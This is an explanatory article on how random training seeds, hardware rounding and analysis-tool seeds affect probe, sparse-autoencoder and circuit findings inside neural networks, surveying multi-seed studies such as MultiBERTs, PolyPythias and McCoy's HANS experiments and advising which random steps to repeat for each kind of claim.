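# How training seeds affect what we measure inside neural networks

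## What a training seed changes, and why one model can mislead

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights, then repeatedly feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. After thousands of these steps, the network can label photographs or continue a sentence. Training again from different random values usually produces a network that performs about as well but has different weights and sometimes reaches its answers in a different way.

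The random values come from a generator, a routine that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The *training seed* is the seed for the generator used in training, and it fixes the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. The rest of the training setup (the architecture, data, objective, and settings) is the *training recipe*. One recipe with one training seed produces one model, called a *run*.

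Researchers who study what goes on inside a network usually examine a single training run. But they mostly want to learn about the training recipe, such as whether a certain kind of data or architecture produces networks that represent grammar or deception. How safely they can generalize from one run to the recipe depends on how much a network's internals can change with the seed.

### Where chance enters training

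*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the usual sources of variation between training runs. Four of them use the random number generator: the initial weights, the shuffling of the training data, random changes to the examples, such as flipping a photograph, and operations like dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The fifth is rounding in the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic, which can differ from one run to the next regardless of the generator.

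A new training seed can change which texts are grouped together in a language model's training data, as well as when they appear in training. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a model whose every training step outsiders can replay. The training seed starts a random number generator that picks which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplies the next document, and other generators shuffle the files and the documents within them. The software then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into stretches of fixed length, so the shuffling affects which texts share a stretch. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) also shuffled the data before cutting it for the suite of models they trained from many seeds in *PolyPythias*.

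Hardware affects results through rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of adding can change the result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, where the last binary digits of the sum depend on which number is added second. A GPU splits a long sum across thousands of parallel lanes, and the partial sums may be added in a different order each time. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) describes an experiment in which one network was trained repeatedly with every random choice fixed. The runs were identical on an ordinary processor, but on a GPU the weights had diverged within 100 steps. Donaghy and colleagues point out that the same seed also produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU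 and an Apple GPU.

Summers and Dinneen found that a rounding error in one weight can have an effect similar to that of a completely new set of initial weights. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. The standard deviation of its accuracy was between 0.22 and 0.25 percentage points whichever source they varied, and 0.26 when they varied everything at once. Pairs of runs disagreed on roughly one test image in ten, although accuracy stayed close to 90%. They also compared two copies of the network that differed at the start only in a single weight, by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, one copy scored 41.27% and the other 30.85%. Both copies finished training near 90% accuracy, but they had become different networks.

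Training amplifies small differences, so any one source of chance is enough to produce a different network, and combining several sources adds little further variation. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports the same pattern on a larger scale. Changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points over 4,000 runs, compared with 0.160 when every source of chance varied.

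Hardware noise is not always that large. In the speech-modelling project *GSLM2* (2026), researchers repeated one stage of training eight times with the same seed and estimated that the remaining variance was less than a tenth of the variance from changing the seed. Engineers can also remove the noise entirely, as DeepSeek did in the training software for its V4 model, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). This helps people repeat a run exactly, but repeating a run with one seed doesn't show what a different seed would have produced.

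The effect of a small change also depends on when in training it occurs. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all training noise, copied a network partway through training, slightly changed one copy, and continued training both identically. Changing a single weight near the start led the copies to different solutions, but the same change later did not. Networks that had already been through pre-training, the long first stage on general data, were orders of magnitude more stable, though their stability varied a good deal between tasks.

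### What researchers look at inside a network

When a trained network processes a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. The list at a given layer is the network's *representation* of the sentence. Information can be spread across several activations, just as speed, engine revs and fuel use together can indicate that a car is driving uphill, though no single dial does.

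A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property of the input from a network's representation. It learns from labeled examples how to weigh the values in the representation. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a successful probe shows only that the representation correlates with the property. The network itself may not use the property at all.

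Probes find only what researchers choose to look for, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) doesn't require them to choose in advance. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each representation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. This set is the SAE's *dictionary*, and one direction, together with the inputs that activate it, is a *feature*. Sharkey and colleagues mention a dictionary for GPT-4 with 16 million entries.

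A *circuit* is a small set of a model's components that carries out a given behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits by altering components and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Each of these methods produces a *representation statistic*, a number computed from a model's internal activations or weights and offered as evidence about the model. One example is a probe's accuracy, which is the only thing most probing studies report, according to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026). People usually want to use such a number to conclude that models of a certain kind encode a concept, or that one kind of training instils it better than another. *Rift* (2026), for instance, concludes that deception has a largely shared signature inside language models because probes still work when carried from one model family to another. Companies also use these methods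 on their own products. Anthropic used SAE features, among other methods, in its 2026 alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) describes the difficulty as a sampling problem. Researchers study particular models but aim to make claims about a population of models, most of which they have never examined.

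### One probe, two models, four points

Suppose a team wants to know whether the choice of training data affects how well language models encode grammatical number (whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural). The team trains model A on one dataset and model B on another, keeps the rest of the training setup the same, and fits a probe to each model. On 10,000 test sentences, the probe's accuracy is 0.81 for A and 0.77 for B. Random variation in which sentences end up in a test set that large typically shifts either score by only a fraction of a percentage point, so the gap looks decisive. The team is ready to conclude that training on the first dataset makes models encode grammatical number better.

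Then somebody repeats model A's training several times, changing only the seed. The probe's accuracy in these runs ranges from 0.76 to 0.83, so model B's 0.77 would not stand out.

Between A and B, the team changed the dataset on purpose, but the random draw changed too. Using the same seed for both models would have done little to fix this. It would have given them the same initial weights, but Summers and Dinneen got the full spread among runs that all started from the same weights. A bigger test set would not have helped either. With a million sentences, the team would know the probe's accuracy in this particular A almost exactly, but they would know no more than before about its accuracy in another model trained the same way.

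The datasets may still differ despite the reruns. If someone reran B as well, its scores might cover the same range as A's, or they might be clearly lower, which would mean the first dataset is better on average. One model per dataset is not enough to tell which is true.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 runs of BERT, a widely used language model. They make the general point that a finding about one set of trained weights holds for those weights, but one set cannot show whether it also holds for the procedure that produced them.

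Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, were fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek, and accuracy would not improve. For several weeks they blamed the training data and built five more datasets. Eventually they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The spread was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been interpreting. They had assumed, without testing, that the same recipe would give the same score each time. The results of Kwok and colleagues might also have suggested that fine-tuning would vary less between seeds.

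*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) describes an older case. Two systems for finding names in text had published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%, but when other researchers reran both with many seeds, the system with the lower published score did better. Coakley and Gundersen also ran 186 experiments 100 times each to see how much results vary.

Networks can differ more in their internal representations than in their task scores. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights. Their accuracy stayed between 84.4% and 85.9%. The researchers then measured how similarly each network represented every pair of 1,000 test images. By the last layer, two networks shared on average only 44% of the variance in these similarities. Training on entirely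 separate photographs of the same categories reduced the shared variance by a similar amount. Networks with a second architecture shared more of the variance, at 71%.

A circuit's location can also vary with the seed. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), runs of a very small language model learned to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words on much the same schedule. But the key attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, were in different layers in different runs.

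Many results hold when the seed changes. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes for seven linguistic properties, such as part of speech, on ten runs at each of five model sizes, and the results were largely consistent across seeds. At the largest size, though, two of the ten runs went wrong during training and ended with clearly lower accuracy, so either one alone would have been misleading about what the training recipe usually produces. A large gap between models is more likely to hold across seeds than a small one. In *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), a model for ancient texts scores 0.13 higher than the next-best model on a retrieval measure whose standard deviation over three training seeds is 0.029. Some of its smaller leads on other measures are about as large as the variation between seeds.

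### The tool has a seed of its own

Probes and SAEs are also trained, and their training involves randomness. The *analysis seed* is the random seed used to fit a tool to a finished model, and changing it doesn't change the model.

Even when the model is fixed, an analysis tool's results may change with the tool's own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to the same language model, using the same text in the same order, and varied only the SAEs' initial weights. Many features in one SAE had no close counterpart in another. The effect was milder for the tool in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns to trace a model's output back to the internal parts responsible for it. Most of its scores barely changed across three analysis seeds, but on one combination of model and test questions,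 the first seed gave 2.99 and the average of all three was 2.50.

Published checks do not always make clear which kind of seed they cover. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent whether an answer is correct, reports results for three seeds in an appendix headed "Seed Robustness". Those seeds control how the data is split into training and test portions, along with some sampling of generated text. The eleven language models, including versions of GPT-2 and Llama, were already trained. For ten of them, the probe's score hardly varied across seeds, which is good evidence that the result does not depend on a lucky split of the data. The check provides no evidence about what a second training run of Llama would produce, though a hurried reader could easily think it does.

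The team with models A and B could make the same mistake. It might refit the probe to model A ten times with new analysis seeds and get 0.81 each time. That would show that the probe is reliable and that 0.81 describes this one model fairly. The team would see the range from 0.76 to 0.83 only if it retrained A with different training seeds.

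## Deciding what the claim is about and which random steps to repeat

Which seeds the team with models A and B should change depends on what it wants to claim. It could claim only that model A encodes grammatical number, that training on A's dataset produces models that do, or that language models do in general. A probe accuracy of 0.81 is good evidence about A, weak evidence about the dataset, and hardly any evidence about language models in general.

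### One model, one recipe or models in general

Interpretability researchers often don't say which of these they mean. Trott distinguishes them using two terms from psychology: idiographic research describes an individual case, while nomothetic research looks for general laws. If the goal is only to describe GPT-2, a map of one of its circuits is enough, but most people who make such maps hope to learn about other models too. Trott quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who in 2020 imagined a periodic table of features that would recur from model to model.

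A sample can support a general law only if it resembles the population. Psychology has struggled with this because so many of its studies of the human mind used English speakers from Western, industrialized countries. Trott defines a model instance as one architecture with one set of initial weights and one training dataset, so changing any of the three gives a different member of the population. Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 have no principled way to say which other models should have it, and nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would look like.

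One objection is that few developers release more than one training seed, so researchers can't study the question. Trott replies that the problem is even worse, because the models that exist are a skewed sample of those that could exist, built by companies and laboratories for their own purposes. But a generalization does not become safer because it is hard to check. Researchers can use the few public sets of repeated runs, as Trott did to study a type of attention head, and a study needs only the kind of variation that its claim is about. Trott also argues that even if automated tools could soon map every new model from scratch, so that nobody needed to extrapolate, researchers would still need a theory of what makes two models alike to make sense of all the maps.

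Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that anyone who studies a result across seeds has implicitly decided that differences between runs are noise. That decision suits a claim about a training recipe, but it is wrong for someone inspecting a single model, because that model's peculiarities may be what they need to find.

### When the training seed matters

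Suppose a company wants to know whether a model it is about to release has a feature that activates on false statements. Customers will use only this set of weights. Retraining from a new seed would produce a different model, so the training seed is irrelevant to the company's question. Biderman and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to training and less to finished models, but they accept that asking why a particular model gave a particular output is useful for product assurance and compliance. Auditors should still refit their tools with new analysis seeds and try fresh inputs, because either could change the answer for this model.

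The training seed matters once the auditors start explaining their result. "The model lacks this feature" is a statement about one set of weights. "Our safety training removed it" compares two ways of training, so testing it takes several runs of each, like the comparison between A's dataset and B's. The company would also need a new audit if it retrained the model, even with the same recipe.

Questions about how a model came to behave as it does can be about the actual training run or about what would happen if training were repeated. In data attribution, researchers try to find the training examples most responsible for a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues explain that some methods estimate what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how much each example affected this particular model. Examples that come later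 in training have more influence, so the two approaches can give different answers, and researchers often confuse them.

The training seed can determine whether an experiment supports the claim that a kind of training *causes* a result. Some researchers train language models on artificial strings of matched brackets before real text, hoping to help them learn the structure of language. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) compares three runs of identical setups at 154 million parameters, in several languages. In some setups, the bracket training made learning more efficient in one run and less efficient in another, so a team that trained only once could have reported either a benefit or a harm, depending on the run. One setup did improve consistently.

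Three seeds can be enough for one conclusion from an experiment and too few for another. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), bracket training raised the average score on a set of practical tasks by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three runs. This gain is convincing because the score without bracket training varied by only 0.5. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 and the baseline varied by 1.6, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. The same problem arises with probe accuracies and SAE features as with these task scores.

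Claims about language models in general need more than extra seeds. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) measures how far apart the predictions of different models are in Pythia, a family of open language models made for research. Fully trained models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their seed were about 0.1 bits per byte apart, while models of different sizes were between 0.15 and 1.7 bits per byte apart. Ten seeds of one recipe therefore cover only a small part of the population of language models. A general claim needs several architectures, sizes and datasets, with more than one run of each. The language of the training data matters too. Biderman and colleagues cite the "Bender Rule", the principle that researchers should state which languages they studied, since many papers about "language models" cover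 only English-centric ones.

### The random steps in order

Training starts from random *initial weights*. Redrawing only these weights, with the data in the same order, shows how much the starting point can change the result. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion parameters varied greatly between seeds, even when only the initial weights changed. Such repeats can't show that the initial weights matter more than other sources of randomness, because almost any other disturbance may produce a similar spread.

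The next random step is the *order of the data*. Changing it tests, for example, whether a finding depends on which examples came last in training. It doesn't test the effect of different data, since every run uses the same corpus. Several public sets of repeated runs change the data order and the initial weights together. These runs can support a claim about a recipe, but researchers can't use them to separate the two effects.

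*Hardware rounding* has no seed to change. Switching off the noise it causes slowed individual operations by about 15% in the software that Summers and Dinneen tested. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that, even with deterministic settings, different types of graphics processor, such as NVIDIA's H100 and V100, can carry out operations in different orders and so train models with similar accuracy but very different predictions. Running the same seed several times shows whether the seed is enough to recreate a model. A claim about a recipe needs no separate hardware repeats, because each new training run already includes this noise unless someone has switched it off.

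Many models then go through *fine-tuning*, a shorter round of training for a particular task or style. Repeating only this stage is the right test for a claim about fine-tuning one base model, but it usually understates how much complete runs of a recipe would differ. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small models that shared the first part of their training, then continued separately. The longer the shared part, the less the finished models disagreed. Sellam and colleagues covered both stages by fine-tuning each of their 25 BERT runs five times for each task.

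The spread from fine-tuning alone can still be large. The Greek reasoning scores described earlier differed by almost eight points across three seeds. More pre-training doesn't always make a model less sensitive to small changes, either. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from three pre-training checkpoints, and the one with the most pre-training was the most sensitive on two of the five tasks.

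The next random step is *fitting a probe or SAE*. Repeating it with new analysis seeds tests only the tool, as in the example of model A. If researchers fit one probe to each of ten runs, some of the spread across runs comes from the probes. If they fit three probes to each run, they can separate this from the effect of training, because the spread within a run comes from the tool and the spread between the runs' averages comes mostly from training.

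The last random step is the *choice of inputs*. Testing on a new sample of sentences shows whether the result depended on the original ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that repeated runs disagreed more about specialised material, such as music notation, chess games and computer-checked proofs, than about ordinary web text. A result that is stable across seeds on everyday sentences may therefore be less stable on unusual ones.

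### A change in the eleventh decimal place

The two networks described earlier started out differing by one rounding step in a single weight. In the same 2021 work, Summers and Dinneen made this change, which they put at about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, in 100 training runs, each time to a randomly chosen weight in the first layer. The accuracy of the finished networks had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points, compared with 0.26 when all the usual sources of chance varied together. Pairs of networks disagreed almost equally often in the two cases.

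The result was much the same for a small language model and for a larger image classifier trained 20 times. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, an easy task, where pairs disagreed on 0.30% of images after the tiny change and 0.56% when everything varied. The tiny change altered no test predictions in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, but the instability returned when one hidden layer was added.

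This makes it hard to divide the variation among its sources. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds, and concluded that the graphics processors were the main source of randomness. But if they had removed the hardware noise and varied only the initial weights, the weights might well have looked like the main source instead.

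In later experiments by Kwok and colleagues, a small change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect than one made at the start. Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, still got nearly the full spread in accuracy when they kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data. The results may differ because Summers and Dinneen let the random draws continue after that point, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. The two teams also measured different things. Kwok and colleagues tested whether the error rises when the weights of two finished networks are blended, which is a sign that training has led to separate solutions. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly made training less sensitive to changes at the start, but didn't remove the sensitivity.

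Summers and Dinneen left larger transformers, the networks behind today's language models, to future work. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models from different seeds grow more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement falls slowly with size. In one model family, it roughly halved between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters. Both results concern predictions, so they don't show whether internal representations become more alike at the same rate.

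### Public sets of repeated runs

Few teams can afford to train a language model many times, so much of the work on training seeds relies on runs that others have released. The MultiBERTs of Sellam and colleagues are 25 runs of a single size of BERT, and each took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Only five of the runs include checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), with 28 for each run. BERT fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, so results may not carry over to the models behind chatbots. The runs also differ from the original BERT because its exact training data is unavailable and the team changed some settings. The original scores higher than all 25 runs on one benchmark and lower than all of them on another. The MultiBERTs therefore show how much results vary under their own training recipe, and the original BERT may fall outside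 that range.

The Mistral project (unrelated to the company Mistral AI) released ten training runs of GPT-2 in 2021, five at each of two sizes, with about 600 checkpoints per run. One of the larger models has a known fault. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) excludes that model and uses four seeds at each size.

PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues, has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. They chose more seeds and checkpoints over larger models because they had limited computing power. Each seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. Van der Wal and colleagues also mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but the team that trained them has not released them.

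Researchers who use PolyPythias have to decide what to do with the two 410-million-parameter runs that went wrong. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence* leaves them out. That is reasonable for a study of successful training, but it means the claim doesn't cover everything the recipe produces, since two of the ten runs failed.

Larger sets have appeared since. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets at 14 sizes with three seeds each. These models are useful for testing claims about the effects of training data because the other settings stay the same at each size. The largest models have about a billion parameters, and their accuracy had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 percentage points. At every smaller size, the runs with the second and third seeds stop after 25% of their target computation, so a fair comparison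 between seeds at those sizes has to use unfinished models.

Delphi, a 2026 suite from the Marin Community, includes larger models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used three runs at each of eleven sizes, up to 9.7 billion parameters. *Meta Models* (2026) counts 88 runs in the suite, but only one at the largest computing budget. That run produced a model with 25 billion parameters, according to Marin Community's model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The models received no instruction tuning or safety training. To study how such training affects representations, a team could take several runs from one of these suites and fine-tune each with several seeds.

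Results from small models are only a rough guide to large ones. Magnusson and colleagues ranked their datasets using models with 150 million parameters, then checked the ranking against the models with a billion parameters. The small-model ranking was correct for about 80% of dataset pairs, which makes it useful for choosing data with less compute.

The table shows what to repeat for each type of claim.

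| Claim | What to repeat | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| This model encodes a property | Fitting the tool and choosing the inputs | Whether any other model encodes it, even one from the same recipe |
| This fine-tuning changes how this base model encodes a property | Fine-tuning with several seeds, and the same for any alternative fine-tuning; fit the tool to each model | Whether the change would occur in another pre-training run |
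| This recipe produces models that encode a property | Complete training runs with new initial weights and data order; fit the tool to each run | Whether other recipes would do the same |
| One dataset or training method causes a stronger encoding than another | Several complete runs of each, with all other settings the same | Whether the effect holds at other sizes or in other architectures |
| One random step is enough to change the encoding | That step alone, with every other source of chance fixed | What share of the total variation it causes |
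| Language models in general encode a property | Several runs of each of several architectures, sizes and datasets | Whether it holds for kinds of model outside the sample |

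## Checking whether equally accurate runs behave alike

A team with several runs of one training recipe should compare their behavior before comparing their internals. A network computes its answers from its activations, so two runs that answer the same question differently must differ somewhere inside. If a recipe produces two types of run, a probe fitted to a single run may describe only one type.

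The team comparing models A and B wanted to know how well each encodes grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a network can choose "are" by tracking the subject, or it can copy the number of the nearest noun and wrongly choose "is". In many ordinary sentences, both rules give the same verb because the nearest noun is the subject or has the same number as the subject. Two runs of A could therefore score alike on ordinary text while following different rules and carrying different information about number in their activations.

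Runs that behave alike may still work differently inside. But comparing their answers requires no probe or SAE, so it is an easy first check.

### One hundred fine-tuned copies of BERT

Much of the later work on this problem starts from an experiment by McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top.

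On ordinary MNLI examples that the models had not seen, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 runs got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong.

The researchers then used HANS, a test designed to catch shortcuts. A model trained on MNLI can learn to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This assumption is wrong for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such subject-object swaps, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across runs, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. Guessing would have scored 50%. Depending on the run, someone who trained only one model could have concluded that this training procedure teaches BERT to ignore word order completely or to respect it most of the time.

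Some failures didn't depend on the seed. No run scored above 4% on pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", where the first sentence is passive and the second reverses who helped whom. Any one of the 100 runs would have revealed this weakness, but it took many runs to show that models trained this way generally have it.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, later found that these runs fall into separate groups in weight space. Like Kwok and colleagues, they blended the weights of two runs and checked whether the error rose, in this case on ordinary MNLI examples. The error stayed low between two runs that both did well on the word-overlap part of HANS, and between two that both did badly, but it rose between a good run and a bad one. Grouping the runs by these increases in error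 predicted their HANS accuracy, even though the grouping used only ordinary data. Runs in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure, while those in the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in models fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases and to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In the paraphrase models, runs near the middle of a group became more firmly part of it as training continued, so longer training would probably not have merged the groups. Runs near the boundary behave a little like those in the other group, though, and the groups also differ somewhat in their ordinary MNLI scores, within the narrow range McCoy and colleagues reported.

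Runs that do well on the word-overlap examples differ from runs that do badly mostly in their later layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst of McCoy's runs on these examples and joined the early layers of one run directly to the later layers of another. When they made the join early in the network, accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples hardly fell. When the first run supplied more than about three-quarters of the layers, accuracy fell considerably if one run was good and the other bad, but hardly at all if both came from the same group. A probe of the early layers might therefore give the same result for both groups even when a probe of the last layers would not. The early layers may be similar partly because the runs shared their pre-training, so the similarity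 might not hold for runs trained separately from the start.

### Scores that form two clusters

Networks trained from scratch can split into even more distinct groups. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, using 50 seeds for each version of the data. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, and every run scored 100% on new questions of the same kind.

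On questions where the rules give different answers, the runs that stabilized ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy. Others swung between the rules during training, so their final scores depended on when training stopped. Qin and colleagues measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints, 2,000 steps apart.

The training data affected how much the seeds disagreed. Besides questions, the models were also trained on statements that they only had to copy. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, all 50 runs failed to learn the correct rule. When most of them did, runs usually learned it. With certain mixtures, some runs learned the rule and others didn't. The seed can therefore strongly affect which rule a model learns under one training recipe but not under a slightly different one.

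In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined how such clusters affect averages. In one experiment, they trained 80 runs of the question-forming model at different depths. The three-layer models formed a single group with scores around 70%, so the mean described a typical run fairly well. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%. If 56 of 80 runs scored 100% and the other 24 scored 0%, the mean would also be 70%, but no run would have a score close to that. Reporting the share of runs that succeeded and the average score of the successful runs is more informative.

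Differences between seeds can also make progress look sudden. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size to do addition, then tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high one. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size, but someone who trained one model per size would see a jump where a run first landed in the high cluster, and could see smooth or abrupt improvement depending on the seeds.

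To test larger models without full pre-training, Zhao and colleagues gave new random weights to the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5, an open language model, and continued training it. They did this 80 times with the half-billion-parameter version, on news text mixed with 10% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. One cluster of runs scored near 0%, and the other scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The clusters therefore mostly separated runs that had learned to answer in the right format from runs that had not. All the runs of a model three times larger scored around the guessing rate or above.

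All-or-nothing scoring can create clusters where the underlying ability varies smoothly, but the clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis using the probability that the models gave to the correct answers. The training loss formed a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so the split couldn't be seen from the loss. The models were small or partly retrained, so these results don't show how often full pre-training of a large model produces clusters.

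The seed affected only some behaviours of the Greek reasoning models described earlier. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs, the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% and varied with accuracy. But the models always reasoned in Greek, and their average reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words across the runs.

Internal statistics can differ between behavioural clusters too. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. The networks could succeed in training by counting the brackets or by checking that they were properly nested, and all scored at least 99% on ordinary strings. On strings where the two rules give different answers, most of the networks fell into a counting cluster or a nesting cluster. Networks with attention heads that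 tracked nesting on ordinary strings were more likely to follow the nesting rule when the rules disagreed. A researcher who examined a single nesting network could easily have reported such a head as typical of the whole set. The 270 networks combined 18 training setups with 15 seeds each, so the clusters don't show the effect of the seed alone. In networks with two or three layers, however, the seed did influence which rule the network followed.

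### Evidence that runs mostly agree

In PolyPythias, the largest public comparison of language-model seeds, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was generally steady across seeds. They compared each run's accuracy on four tests with the mean for its model size and flagged any run more than two standard deviations away. They flagged only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, which were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss.

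This rule worked here, but it can miss failures when there are only ten runs, because bad runs also increase the standard deviation. If three of ten runs failed equally badly and the other seven were identical, the failed runs would be only about 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. A plot of all ten scores would make the failures obvious.

Statistics of the weights also set the two outliers apart. Van der Wal and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to sort each run's checkpoints into five states based on these statistics. The normal runs went through the states in the same order, but the outliers departed from it well before their test scores fell. The method was still of little use as an early warning, because reliably predicting the final score required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

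The runs agreed less about individual answers than about total scores. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of the run with seed 0, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two runs always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. On a four-option test where chance agreement is 25%, two runs with that kappa would give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Kappa was higher early in training, about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, when accuracy was still poor. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the runs were all giving the same wrong default answers at that stage, so high agreement doesn't always mean that runs have learned the same thing.

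Probe results also varied little between seeds. The seven properties tested included parts of speech, links between words in a sentence, names, sentiment and topic. For each property, van der Wal and colleagues trained a probe on a weighted average of all the layers, with a penalty that favoured simple probes. They recorded how well the probe classified words and how simply it could do so. In most cases, both measures began improving after about 1,000 steps and levelled off around step 10,000, whatever the seed.

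These results are good evidence that the amount of linguistic information a probe can recover doesn't depend much on the seed. They don't show that different runs store the information in the same way, because each run had its own probe, which could adapt to that run's arrangement. The researchers also measured the angle between probes, but they compared successive checkpoints of the same run. Similar angles across seeds mean that the runs changed at a similar pace, though they could have used quite different directions.

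*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) also found that most results were stable when it compared three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training conditions. It converted accuracy to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the gap between the best and worst seed. The median gap was 0.02, and 90% of the gaps were at most 0.16. Gaps tended to be larger for phenomena on which the models did relatively badly. The scale deliberately shrinks differences near or below chance, so it would understate a split like the one among McCoy's runs, many of which scored far below chance.

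The steady results are compatible with the clusters because most of the tests in PolyPythias measure general ability, and runs that follow different rules can do equally well on them. McCoy and colleagues also found consistent scores on their ordinary test, and saw the split only on examples designed to reveal it.

### Comparing the full predictions

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because they record only which option a model prefers. Fehlauer and colleagues compared the probabilities that different runs give to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If one run gives token s the probability p(s) and another gives it q(s), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

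KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

where the sum covers all possible tokens. It is zero if the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and over many positions in a sample of text.

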